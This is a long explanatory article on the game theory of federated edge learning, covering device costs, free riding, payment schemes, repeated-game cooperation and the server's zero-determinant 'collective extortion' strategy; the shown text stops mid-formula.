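# Federated edge learning as a multi-player game: why devices defect and how incentive schemes try to keep them contributing

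## Federated edge learning and what it costs a device

Federated edge learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on the phones, sensors, cameras, vehicles and other devices that collect it near the edge of a network. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a coordinating server, often at a nearby base station, which merges the updates. The server never receives the raw data. Google introduced federated learning to improve its phone keyboard's predictions without collecting what people type. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and deployments that reach millions of devices.

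Federated learning keeps the data on the devices, so much of the work happens there too. The devices usually belong to someone other than the server's operator, and each owner gives up some of their own resources for a model that everybody shares. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call this the participation dilemma: owners may refuse to contribute without something in return, or only pretend to contribute.

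### One training round

The server sends the current model to the devices it has picked. Each device trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update, which is either the changed model or just the changes. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and sends that out. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes this exchange as repeating until the model reaches a target accuracy.

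An experiment in *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (Gao, Tavallaie and Zomaya, 2026) gives a sense of scale. It uses 100 simulated devices, each holding 600 images of handwritten digits, to train a small neural network with 199,210 adjustable numbers, about 0.8 megabytes at four bytes each. In each training round, the server picks ten devices. Each chosen device downloads the numbers, goes through its 600 images five times in batches of ten, making 300 small corrections, and uploads as many numbers as it received. The task, meaning the whole training of one model, takes 100 rounds.

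### What a device spends

Researchers have measured energy use better than any other burden on the device. Gao's team ran the local training on three models of Google Pixel phone and recorded the battery charge that Android attributed to it. The lowest reading was 0.29 milliampere-hours (mAh), or about 4 joules, for digits on a Pixel 5. The highest was 7.98 mAh, or about 111 joules, for 900 small colour images on a Pixel 8a. Typical phone batteries hold 3,000 to 5,000 mAh, according to *MobileFineTuner* (2025), so even the highest reading is less than 0.3% of a full charge. At that rate, a device that trains in 20 rounds of a 200-round task would use 3 to 5% of one charge. On the colour images, the newer Pixel 8a drew about three times as much as the Pixel 5.

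Those networks are tiny, and the figures exclude the radio's energy use. *Moss* (2025), which proposes a method for devices that run models of different sizes, counts the energy used by all the phone's hardware, including the network module. It measured five rounds and scaled the results up to estimate the full task. Its method needed 7.2 kilojoules on average, or 10.8% of the battery of a Huawei Mate X3. The rival method that used the most energy needed 79.6 kilojoules, more than the battery holds.

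Large language models put an even heavier load on a device. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, adapted a model with three billion parameters to one user's history on an iPhone 17 Pro. Their test was not federated, but each phone in a federated version would do the same kind of local work. Training on a history of 405 records took 1.74 hours and used 26.2 kilojoules, or 47% of a charge. Training on 987 records emptied a full battery a little over halfway through. Training used about 0.04 joules per token (a word or piece of a word), so a round that trained on 100,000 tokens would use about 4 kilojoules, or 7% of a charge.

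At 30 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 26.2 kilojoules cost about a fifth of a cent. An owner would notice the effect on the phone more than the cost. The phone heated up within minutes and slowed to about half its initial training speed. The training app also had to stay open with the screen on the whole time, because iOS gave background work no access to the graphics processor. Khan, Pandey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Federated Learning for Edge Networks* that a device can raise its processor frequency to finish sooner, but may use more energy by doing so.

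Network traffic is the other large burden on a device. Gao and colleagues cite a Meta experiment on more than a million devices, in which on-device computing caused about half of federated training's carbon emissions and communication caused nearly all the rest. Carbon is only a rough proxy for what an owner pays, since much of it comes from the network, but on a metered connection the owner does pay for every download and upload.

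Taking part also puts users' privacy at risk. The raw data stays on the device, but updates carry traces of it, and Geyko and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can reconstruct a user's data from them. Tu and colleagues describe an attack by someone other than the server, who poses as an ordinary participant to learn about other participants' data. The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data visibly changes the result. Talwar, Wang and colleagues (2023), at Apple, note that adding the noise on each device requires little trust but provably limits how useful the result can be, while adding it centrally works better but requires a party that everyone trusts.

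Papers on incentives compress all this into a formula. In Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Federated Edge Learning Participation Dilemma*, the cost to device *i* is

β*ᵢ* × *sᵢ* + γ*ᵢ* × *wᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the number of samples it trains on, *wᵢ* reflects the size of the model and the quality of the wireless link, and β*ᵢ* and γ*ᵢ* are constants. Privacy does not appear in it. Even the energy part is easy to get wrong. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning (2026)* compares two formulas for computing energy inside the same training system. With one of them the system reached 80% accuracy on pictures of clothing for roughly 1,000 joules; with the other it needed more than 5,000. A server that plans its training by the wrong formula can waste most of the energy it asks for.

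### What comes back, and what the server cannot see

In return for taking part, a device gets the finished model, which is better than any it could train alone. Some schemes also pay devices. In Khan and colleagues' scheme, for instance, the base station announces a rate in dollars per unit of local training. The model is a weaker incentive than money because, as Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya observe, its benefits often arrive late, are uncertain and go to everyone who takes part.

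A server that pays devices for work cannot easily verify that they did it. *Nothing Wasted* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. The server has no access to the local data, so it cannot check the amount of data or the effort spent on it. Different devices also usually hold quite different kinds of data, so the server cannot infer the amount on one device from what the others send. Privacy technology makes verification harder still. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google's phone keyboard uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals to the server only the sum of many updates. The server therefore cannot inspect one phone's contribution.

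### Three ways of defecting

A device can avoid every cost in the formula above, and the privacy risk, by not taking part in training. It may still receive the model, depending on the server. In the system of Hu, Li and colleagues, all connected devices receive the finished model, including those that did not train.

A device can also join but train on only part of its data. This reduces computing in proportion to the samples it skips, but not communication, since the update is the same size either way. Hu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the device may also benefit by later using the held-back data to improve the finished model for itself alone. In their experiments, such a device trains on 1.8% of its data, or about 13 of 750 images.

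A device can also fake its update. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list several ways to do this. The device may return the model unchanged, return it with a little random noise added, or subtract two successive versions of the shared model and submit the difference as its own update. It still has to download and upload the model, but it does almost no computing and exposes none of its owner's data. Training usually still converges with such free riders, though they lower the quality of the model. A separate field of research studies whether a server can detect them.

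Game-theoretic work often uses "defect" more narrowly. Hu, Wang and colleagues say a device defects when it trains on only part of its data, however large, and the server defects when it keeps the finished model to itself.

### Diminishing returns

Part of the temptation lies in how little one device's data changes the result. Hu, Wang and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 6,000 samples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fitted a curve to its error rate:

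error = 13.2 × *N*^(−0.7)

where *N* is the total number of images that all devices train on. Each doubling of *N* cuts the error by about 38%, which is a large gain at first and a small one later.

| Images used in training | Error on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 108 | 50% |
| 750 | 13% |
| 1,500 | 7.9% |
| 3,000 | 4.9% |
| 6,000 | 3.0% |

The simulated system has eight devices with 750 images each. If all eight train on all their images, *N* is 6,000 and the error is 3.0%. If one of them cuts back to 1.8% of its images, the error rises only to 3.3%, which its owner would hardly notice. If all eight do the same, *N* falls to 108 and the model gets half the digits wrong.

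The curve is only approximate. Below about 40 images it gives an error above 100%, which is impossible, and it depends only on the number of images, not on what they show. In one of Gao's settings, each device holds images of only two of the ten digits. Losing the only device with any sevens would then raise the error far more than the curve implies, so the curve probably understates what some devices are worth.

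### The terms of the game

A simple example is enough to define the game theory terms for this situation. Suppose eight people each own a device, and full training costs each owner the equivalent of 10 cents in battery use and inconvenience. Each device's data makes the shared model 3 cents more valuable to every owner, and everyone gets the model whether or not their device helped train it.

An action is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the others do. Defection is dominant here because an owner who skips the training saves 10 cents and loses 3, whatever the other seven do.

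A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. All eight owners defecting is a Nash equilibrium, because an owner who alone switched to full training would be 7 cents worse off.

In a social dilemma, the choices that are best for each player individually leave all of them worse off than cooperation would. If all eight devices trained, each would gain 14 cents (24 cents of value minus 10 cents of cost), whereas each gets nothing when all defect. Hu, Wang and colleagues prove that defection is also the dominant strategy in their model of federated edge learning, for both the server and the devices.

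A scheme is individually rational if taking part leaves a participant no worse off than staying out. A payment of 5 cents for full training is too low because the owner still loses 2 cents, but 7 cents or more is enough. A scheme is incentive compatible if a participant does best by reporting its private information truthfully. Refunding whatever cost a device reports is not incentive compatible, because an owner whose true cost is 10 cents gains by reporting 15. A fixed price removes the motive to lie because no report can change it, though it may be too low for some owners and higher than necessary for others.

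### How deployed systems recruit phones

The large consumer systems mostly avoid the question of what to pay users by making the burden on each device too small to notice. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, a help page for its phone keyboard, federated learning runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. Google applies the same three conditions to its voice assistant in *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*. Training therefore doesn't run down the battery, usually adds nothing to the data bill, and doesn't slow the phone while someone is using it. The drawback is that the server can train only when phones happen to be available. Gao and colleagues assume that 70% of devices are free only at some hour of the night.

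Federated learning in Google's keyboard is on unless the owner turns it off, and the help page mentions no payment. Since Google describes the aim as better models for everyone, an owner who opts out can apparently still expect the improved keyboard. This is free riding, but it may do little harm when the default keeps so many other phones contributing.

Apple also uses what it calls private federated learning, and its public terms let device owners choose whether to share data. According to *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), owners can turn off the sharing of device analytics altogether. TechRadar's *Apple has a plan for improving Apple Intelligence* reports that Apple's plan to improve those features using data on people's devices covers only those who opt in.

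Some newer designs shift work back to the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposes one for both learning and analytics, in which devices upload encrypted data that only sealed-off server hardware can process. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) describe how Google uses confidential federated analytics to study how on-device generative AI features perform. When the server does the computing, a device does little more than upload its data, but its owner has to trust the server's hardware.

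None of this carries over easily to other edge devices. A roadside camera or a battery-powered sensor may never be idle, plugged in and on free Wi-Fi at the same time, and a company that owns a few hundred of them will notice the resources they use. A server with only eight devices, unlike one with millions, also cannot do without the ones that opt out.

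## The game in which every device and the server defect

The game in *Nothing Wasted*, by Hu and colleagues, has one server and a group of devices (eight in the simulations). Each player chooses once per task whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the others have chosen. The server must return the finished model to every device or to none. "Device" and "server" here mean whoever owns or runs the machine and bears its costs.

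### The two payoffs

In simplified notation, device *i* receives

*uᵢ* = *b* × *vᵢ* + (1 − *aᵢ*) × *kᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is device *i*'s choice, which is 1 if it trains on all its data and 0 if it holds some back. The server's choice, *b*, is 1 if it returns the model and 0 if it keeps it. The finished model is worth *vᵢ* to the device, and *kᵢ* is what the device saves by training on only part of its data. The device therefore gets *vᵢ* if the server returns the model, plus *kᵢ* if the device holds back data.

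The server receives

*U* = *P*(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) − *b* × *c*

where *P* is the profit it makes from the model's accuracy, *n* is the number of devices, and *c* is the cost of sending the model back to all of them. *P* rises as more devices train on all their data. It doesn't depend on *b*, so the server earns the same from an accurate model whether or not the devices ever see it.

### Why both sides defect

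Defection is dominant for a device. If everyone else's choices are fixed, the device gets *b* × *vᵢ* from full training and *b* × *vᵢ* + *kᵢ* from partial training. The difference, *kᵢ*, is positive and doesn't depend on whether the server returns the model or how many other devices cooperate.

The server also gains *c* by defecting, whatever the devices have done, because it ends up with *P* if it keeps the model and *P* − *c* if it returns it. Since every player strictly gains by defecting, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

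All the players would still prefer universal cooperation to universal defection if two conditions hold:

- *vᵢ* > *kᵢ* for every device, so that the model is worth more to it than the saving;
- *P*(all cooperate) − *P*(all defect) > *c*, so that the extra profit from full training more than covers the cost of returning the model.

If a device does not meet its condition, it is better off when everyone defects, and the server cannot get it to cooperate by offering the model alone. If the server does not meet its own condition, it prefers keeping a poor model to having to send out a good one.

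### The eight devices

The simulations give each device its own values. One in the middle of the range values the model at 1.5 units and saves 0.5 by defecting. Its payoffs are:

| | Server returns the model | Server keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| Device trains on all its data | 1.5 | 0 |
| Device trains on part of it | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The server gains about 25 units of profit when all eight devices move from defection to full training, and returning the model costs it 16. If its profit under universal defection is set at zero, its payoffs are:

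| | Server returns the model | Server keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| All eight devices cooperate | 9 | 25 |
| All eight devices defect | −16 | 0 |

Both conditions hold, since 1.5 is more than 0.5 and 25 is more than 16. If all cooperate, each device gets 1.5 and the server gets 9; if all defect, each device gets 0.5 and the server gets 0. But a device that expects the others to cooperate can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2.0 by holding data back, and a server that expects the same can raise its payoff from 9 to 25 by keeping the model. The server therefore has far more to gain from defecting than a device does, although the literature focuses mostly on the devices.

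With these numbers, delivering the model lowers the server's payoff by 16 units and gives eight mid-range devices a total benefit of only 12. Everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, but universal cooperation yields a combined payoff of 21, while the highest possible, 25, occurs when the devices train in full and the server keeps the model. The model is therefore an inefficient way to reward these particular devices, though we can infer little about real systems because the units are arbitrary.

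### What the payoffs leave out

The game counts any shortfall as defection, so a device that skips one image out of 750 is assigned the same saving *kᵢ* as one that skips nearly all of them. This has little effect on the proof, because if each skipped image saves a little more, a device that gains nothing from accuracy will skip as many as it can. The defectors in the experiments do train on just 1.8% of their data. The simplification matters more for judging an incentive scheme. A scheme that got every device to train on 90% of its images would count as a complete failure, even though it gave the server nearly all the accuracy it wanted.

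Full contribution by every device may not maximize the combined payoff of the server and the devices. Suppose the server's profit rises in proportion to accuracy, and take Hu and colleagues' error curve. If one device trains in full while the rest defect, the error falls from about 50% to 12%, which is worth about 20 of the server's 25 units of profit. The fifth device to join adds less than 0.4 units and the eighth adds about 0.15, but each gives up a saving of 0.5. The curve probably understates what the later devices add, but on these assumptions the server and the devices together would do better if only four devices contributed.

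The game adds up costs and benefits, so a device saves the same amount by defecting whether or not the server returns the model. But a device that withholds data to improve the finished model for itself can do so only if it receives the model. Its incentive to defect should therefore be larger when the server cooperates, though defection remains dominant as long as the device saves some computing either way.

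I expect most readers to object to the assumption that a returned model is worth the same to a device no matter how accurate it is.

A digit reader counts for 1.5 units whether it is wrong half the time or 3% of the time. A device therefore does best when every device defects and the server returns the model anyway.

For the same reason, the devices do not suffer from each other's defection, which makes the game unusual. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) defines a multiplayer social dilemma by three conditions: players never lose when more of the others cooperate, defectors do better than cooperators within a mixed group, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With the server's choice fixed, the eight devices meet the first two conditions but not the third, because each gets 0.5 more when all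 of them defect than when all cooperate. The dilemma is between each device and the server, and the game resembles eight two-player games in which the server must make the same move.

If the model's value depended on accuracy, as it does in some other games, defection might no longer be dominant. If a mid-range device's 1.5 units shrink in proportion to accuracy and the server returns the model, the device's best choice depends on what the other seven devices do. When they train in full, the device loses less than 0.01 units by holding data back and saves 0.5, so it still defects. When they defect, training in full raises accuracy from 50% to 88%. That gain is worth about 0.59 units to the device, more than the 0.5 it would save by defecting, so it trains.

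A similar objection applies to the server's payoff, which fits an operator that can sell the model or use it elsewhere. A company that trains a keyboard model to improve the keyboard on people's phones earns nothing by withholding it, so *P* would fall to almost nothing when *b* is 0, and the server would do better to return the model.

The game also doesn't let a device stay out or train alone. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses training alone as the baseline for individual rationality, which requires a participant to do at least as well in the federation as it could with a model trained on its own data. The 1.5 units are best read as the value of the shared model beyond that of a model the device could train alone.

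### Why payment is no free remedy

The server can remove a device's gain from defecting by paying it at least *kᵢ* on the condition that it trains on all its data. Eight mid-range devices would need 0.5 each, or 4 in total, so a server that also returned the model would keep 5 of its 9 units.

Savings differ between devices and can reach 2 units. If the server doesn't know how much each device saves and wants all eight to train in full, it has to offer each of them 2. That costs 16 and turns its gain of 9 into a loss of 7. Most of the money goes to devices that would have accepted less. Paying each device the saving it reports would not be incentive compatible, because a device could earn more by overstating its saving.

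Hu and colleagues therefore require that the server obtain full contribution without ending up worse off. Economists have a stricter standard, budget balance, which Alkarmi and colleagues define as payments that add up to zero, so the server neither gains nor loses on them. The weak form also allows the server to collect more than it pays out. The payment of 4 units leaves the server better off than universal defection does, but it fails even the weak form because budget balance excludes what the server earns from the model.

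Payments can balance if the participants fund them. In one of the two mechanisms that Alkarmi and colleagues compare, each participant gets its costs back and pays a charge that grows with its benefit from the collaboration. The server breaks even, but some participants have to pay in, which is a demanding requirement for people who are only lending their phones.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, reach a less hopeful result for participants whose data differ. In their scheme, participants report what kind of data they have, and a planner works out how many samples each should supply and pays each the cost of its samples plus or minus a constant. Nobody gains by lying, because the payment cancels the cost, so each participant cares only that the model is accurate enough for it. They prove that, for two participants and under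 certain conditions on how the planner computes the sample amounts, no other payment based on contributions keeps reports truthful. They conclude that some outside budget or sharing of costs is unavoidable, though the planner can set the constants to recover part of its spending.

Both schemes also depend on a reliable measure of what each participant contributed. Procaccia and colleagues leave this to cryptographic proofs and auditable records. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, assume that the server sees only the results of its own tests on the models, not what participants do. The server then has to base payments on test scores, which participants may find ways to raise without making the model more useful. In Hu and colleagues' game, the server would then be paying for full training that it may not have received.

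Paying the devices also leaves the server with an incentive to defect, because it still saves 16 units by keeping the model to itself. It could instead withhold the model openly and pay each device 2 units in money. The server would then keep 9 units, the same as under universal cooperation, and a mid-range device would get 2 units rather than 1.5. But the server would have to identify which devices had trained, and the devices would have to rely on it to pay.

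### Playing more than once

Everything so far concerns a single task. If a server trains a new model every month with the same devices, each player can respond to what the others did last time. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives the standard result for the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game with this structure. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players meet once or a known number of times, but cooperation becomes possible if they don't know how many times they will meet. When the number is known, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last task. Choices in the second-to-last task then can't affect the last one, so nobody has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first task.

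*Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) applies this to companies and hospitals that retrain a shared model at regular intervals. Each participant contributes an agreed amount until one falls short, after which they all permanently return to what they would do in a one-off game. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next task counts relative to the same payoff now. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next task.

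Write *C* for a player's payoff when all cooperate, *T* for what it gets by defecting alone, and *D* for its payoff when all defect. Cooperating for ever is worth *C* / (1 − δ). Defecting now and facing defection ever after is worth *T* + δ*D* / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *D*)

For the mid-range device, this threshold is (2 − 1.5) / (2 − 0.5), or one third. For the server, it is (25 − 9) / (25 − 0), or 0.64. If every player puts at least 64% as much weight on the next task as on the present one, the threat is enough to sustain universal cooperation among eight such devices without any payments.

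In this game the device's threshold simplifies to *kᵢ* / *vᵢ*, and the server's to *c* divided by its gain in profit. Each threshold is below 1 exactly when the player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, so this threat can work if and only if the two conditions stated earlier hold. A device with the highest saving, 2 units, would have to value the model at more than 2 units.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest the effect could be large. With 200 participants and a discount factor of 0.8, their one-off game has 137 free riders, while the best cooperative equilibrium has one. With 181 participants, the data used in training rises from 610,000 samples to about 1.11 million. These figures are calculations of what patient, fully informed players could sustain, not observations of real organisations.

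Edge devices are a harder case because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a server often recruits different consumer devices for different tasks, and such devices act for short-term benefit. Group size may also matter. In simulations of a repeated public goods game by Hilbe and colleagues, strategies that forgive some defection were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while selfish strategies took over in groups of eight. This result may not apply to Hu and colleagues' devices, which, unlike the players in that game, do not benefit from each other's contributions.

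The larger obstacle is that a threat to punish defection works only if the defection can be detected. A device knows at once whether the server has returned the model, but the server cannot directly see whether a device has trained in full. Zhang and colleagues assume that the server can verify contributions, for instance with secure hardware. Otherwise it can judge only by the model's accuracy. When one of the eight devices defects, the model makes only about three more mistakes in a test of 1,000 images, while chance alone typically changes the count by about five. Even if the server noticed the drop in accuracy, it could not tell which device had caused it, and withholding the model would also punish the seven that had trained in full.

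## Collective extortion: the server withholds the finished model

Hu and colleagues propose a milder threat than ending cooperation for good after one defection. After each task, the server decides at random whether to return the next model, with a probability that depends on how the last task went. They choose the probabilities so that the long-run average payoffs of the server and the devices keep a fixed relation, whatever the devices do. This strategy, which they call collective extortion, builds on a discovery about two-player games.

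### How one player can tie two payoffs together

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied two players, X and Y, who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson found that X can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, however Y plays. To do this, X needs to remember only the last round and set a suitable probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes.

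Suppose X wants to gain three times as much as Y, counting only what each earns above the 1 that mutual defection pays. For each outcome, X works out

(X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1)

and changes the probability of cooperating in proportion to the result. If X cooperated in the last round, the change starts from 100%. If X defected, it starts from zero. In Press and Dyson's example, each unit changes the probability by 1/26.

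| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Value of the expression | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The relation holds because X's probability of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling forever. Akin (2012) gives a short proof in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, crediting it to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. The expected changes over *M* rounds add up to X's probability of cooperating at the end minus the probability at the start, because everything in between cancels. This sum lies between −1 and 1, so the average change per round, which is the sum divided by *M*, shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Each change is 1/26 of the expression above, so the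 expression must average zero too. X's average gain over 1 is therefore three times Y's.

This proof makes no assumptions about how Y plays, so the relation holds even if Y remembers the whole history of the game or switches strategies halfway through. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory gives Y no advantage over an X who remembers one round.

Y's behaviour affects how much there is to share. Both players average 1 if Y always defects, while Y averages 1.91 and X 3.73 if Y always cooperates. Y therefore does best by cooperating, although most of the gain goes to X. Press and Dyson call the multiplier, here 3, the extortion factor. They also simulated an X with a factor of 5 against a Y who keeps making small strategy changes that raise Y's own payoff. All ten runs they plot ended at the highest payoffs the relation allows, 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, though they had no proof that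 this always happens.

### From two players to a server and its devices

With *n* devices and a server, each task has 2^(*n*+1) possible outcomes, because each of the *n* + 1 players has two choices. With eight devices, there are 512 outcomes. Hu and colleagues assume that every player remembers only the previous task, so the server's strategy is a list of 512 probabilities of returning the model, one for each possible outcome of that task. Each device has its own list of 512 probabilities of training on all its data.

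Together the lists determine a transition matrix with 512 rows and 512 columns. Each entry is the probability that one outcome follows another, and it is the product of nine probabilities, one per player. No player controls any column alone, but the server alone controls the sum of the 256 columns for outcomes in which it returns the model. In each row, this sum covers every combination of the devices' choices. The probabilities of those combinations add up to 1, which leaves only the server's probability of returning the model. Subtracting 1 in the rows where the server also returned the model last time gives the change in the server's probability after each outcome, just as in the two-player game.

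Once play has stabilized, the server is as likely to return the model in one task as in the next, so this column must average zero. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Press and Dyson's original method, in which a determinant is zero because two of its columns are proportional, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies. Akin's argument also applies to the larger game and does not require the devices to have short memories.

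The server can now pick a combination of payoffs, make its column proportional to that combination, and so force the combination to average zero. Hu and colleagues measure every payoff from its level under universal cooperation. For device *i* that level is *vᵢ*, the value of the model. For the server, call it *U*ᶠ. The enforced relation is

*Ū* − *U*ᶠ = χ × Σ (*ūᵢ* − *vᵢ*)

where the bars mark long-run averages, Σ adds up all the devices, and χ is the extortion factor, which is at least 1. If the devices together average one unit less than they would under universal cooperation, the server averages χ units less.

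To find the return probabilities, let *L* be the profit the server lost to defection in the last task, *K* the total the defecting devices saved, and *V* the sum of all the *vᵢ*. As before, *c* is the cost of returning the model.

- If the server returned the model last time, its payoff was *L* below *U*ᶠ, and the devices together were *K* above *V*. It returns the next model with probability 1 − γ(*L* + χ*K*).
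- If the server kept the model last time, it saved *c*, and the devices lost *V*. It returns the next model with probability γ(*c* + χ*V* − *L* − χ*K*).

The constant γ sets how strongly the server reacts, as 1/26 does in the two-player example. When all devices train in full and the server returns the model, *L* and *K* are both zero, so the server is certain to return the next model. Each defection lowers the probability of return through both the server's lost profit and the device's saving.

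The server can estimate *L* from the model's performance, but to calculate *K* it has to know which devices held data back and how much each of them saved by doing so. Hu and colleagues suggest that a server can roughly estimate from past behaviour what share of its data a selfish device uses. Their strategy still assumes that the server knows the devices' choices, which they acknowledge are hard for it to detect.

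### Which extortion factors are possible

All 512 probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1. A small enough γ keeps the first formula within those limits. The second formula turns negative if *L* + χ*K* exceeds *c* + χ*V*, however small γ is. Since *L* and *K* are both largest when every device defects, that outcome sets the limit. The strategy is feasible only if

χ ≥ (server's profit gain from full training − *c*) / Σ (*vᵢ* − *kᵢ*)

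where *kᵢ* is again what device *i* saves by defecting. The top line is the server's net gain when everyone moves from defection to cooperation, and the bottom line is the devices' combined net gain. Hu and colleagues also list constraints for a negative γ, but that cannot work in this game, because the server's return probability would rise above 1 whenever it had returned the model and some device had defected.

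For the eight mid-range devices, the server's net gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the devices' combined net gain is 8 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 8. The factor must therefore be at least 9/8. At a factor of 1, the server would have to return the model with a probability of about −3% after a task in which everyone defected, which is impossible.

There is no upper limit on the extortion factor the server can enforce, which is unusual for a game with this many players. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, worked out zero-determinant strategies for groups of any size seven years before Hu and colleagues presented theirs as the first to control a whole group of opponents. In the earlier theory, every player has the same choices and payoffs, and one player's power shrinks as the group grows. For example, in a public goods game, players pay into a pot,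 the pot triples, and everyone gets an equal share. A single player in a group of eight cannot enforce a factor above about 1.6, and in very large groups the limit falls to 1.5. Players can exceed the limit only by forming an alliance that uses a joint strategy. The server needs no allies because its decision affects every device in full, however many there are. Hu and colleagues add a player with a different role from all the others, facing opponents whose payoffs differ.

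The server reacts most strongly when γ is 1/(*c* + χ*V*). The two formulas then give the same answer, and what the server itself did last time no longer matters:

probability of returning the model = 1 − (*L* + χ*K*) / (*c* + χ*V*)

For the mid-range devices at a factor of 2, *c* + χ*V* = 16 + 24 = 40. The server always returns the model after a task in which all eight devices trained in full. If all eight defected, *L* + χ*K* = 25 + 8 = 33, and the server returns the model with a probability of 17.5%.

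We can check the relation by supposing that all eight devices defect forever. If we again set the server's profit under universal defection to zero, the server averages −2.8 units, because it pays 16 in 17.5% of tasks. That is 11.8 below the 9 it gets under universal cooperation. Each device averages 0.5 + 0.175 × 1.5, or about 0.76, so the eight together get 5.9 less than their combined 12 under universal cooperation. The server's shortfall is exactly twice the devices' combined shortfall.

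The relation can take many tasks to hold closely. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proves for any number of players that the total expected deviation from such a relation never exceeds a constant, however long the game lasts. Here the constant is 1/γ, or 40 units at a factor of 2, so the average could be off by up to 4 units per task after ten tasks and 0.4 after a hundred. A server that trains one model a month would need more than eight years to complete a hundred tasks.

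For the extortion to work, the devices also have to stay until training ends. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) proves that in the standard two-player dilemma, player X cannot enforce any relation between the two total payoffs alone if player Y is free to end the game after any round.

### Extortionate or generous

The name "collective extortion" is misleading. In Press and Dyson's example, X extorts Y by taking the larger share of any gains above the mutual-defection payoff. Hu and colleagues measure from the universal-cooperation payoff instead, so the server bears the larger share of any shortfall. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, reserve "extortionate" for strategies that use the mutual-defection baseline and call those that use the cooperation baseline "generous". *Blockchain and Federated Edge Learning for Privacy-Preserving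 Mobile Crowdsensing* (2021) applies the cooperation baseline to two players, a leader and a requestor, under the name "cooperation-enforcing control".

Hu and colleagues note that the server could use other baselines, and the choice strongly affects who gains. The table compares the two baselines for the mid-range devices, with a factor of 2 and the strongest possible reaction. The payoffs are long-run averages per task.

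| | All eight devices train in full | All eight devices defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline at universal cooperation** | | |
| Server returns the model | 100% of the time | 17.5% of the time |
| Server's payoff | 9 | −2.8 |
| Each device's payoff | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| **Baseline at universal defection** | | |
| Server returns the model | 82.5% of the time | never |
| Server's payoff | 11.8 | 0 |
| Each device's payoff | 1.24 | 0.5 |

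If all eight devices switch from defection to full training, each gains about 0.74 units under either baseline. The truly extortionate version gives the server more in both cases by withholding the model from fully cooperative devices in about one task out of six, which many owners would regard as cheating.

Hu and colleagues present their strategy as a way to get full contribution without economic loss to the server, which is true once the devices cooperate. While the devices still defect, the server does worse than if it kept the model, and a higher factor increases the gap. At a factor of 4, the server returns the model to eight defecting devices 36% of the time and loses 5.75 units on average.

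A higher factor also gives the devices less reason to train. At 9/8, the lowest feasible factor, the server never returns the model after universal defection, and each device gains 1 unit if all switch to full training. The gain falls to 0.74 at a factor of 2 and 0.46 at a factor of 4. As the factor grows without limit, the devices' combined payoff approaches 12 whatever they do, so the gain from training approaches zero. Press and Dyson describe the two-player version of this extreme, in which one player can fix the other's average payoff at any level between 1 and 3. A server that wants the devices to train should therefore choose a factor close to the minimum.

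### Why adapting devices should end up training in full

A fixed relation between payoffs does not by itself make anyone cooperate. The devices also have to notice which choice pays better and move towards it. Hu and colleagues assume that each device trains in full with some probability *q* and adjusts it after every task:

new *q* = *q* × *W*_C / *W*

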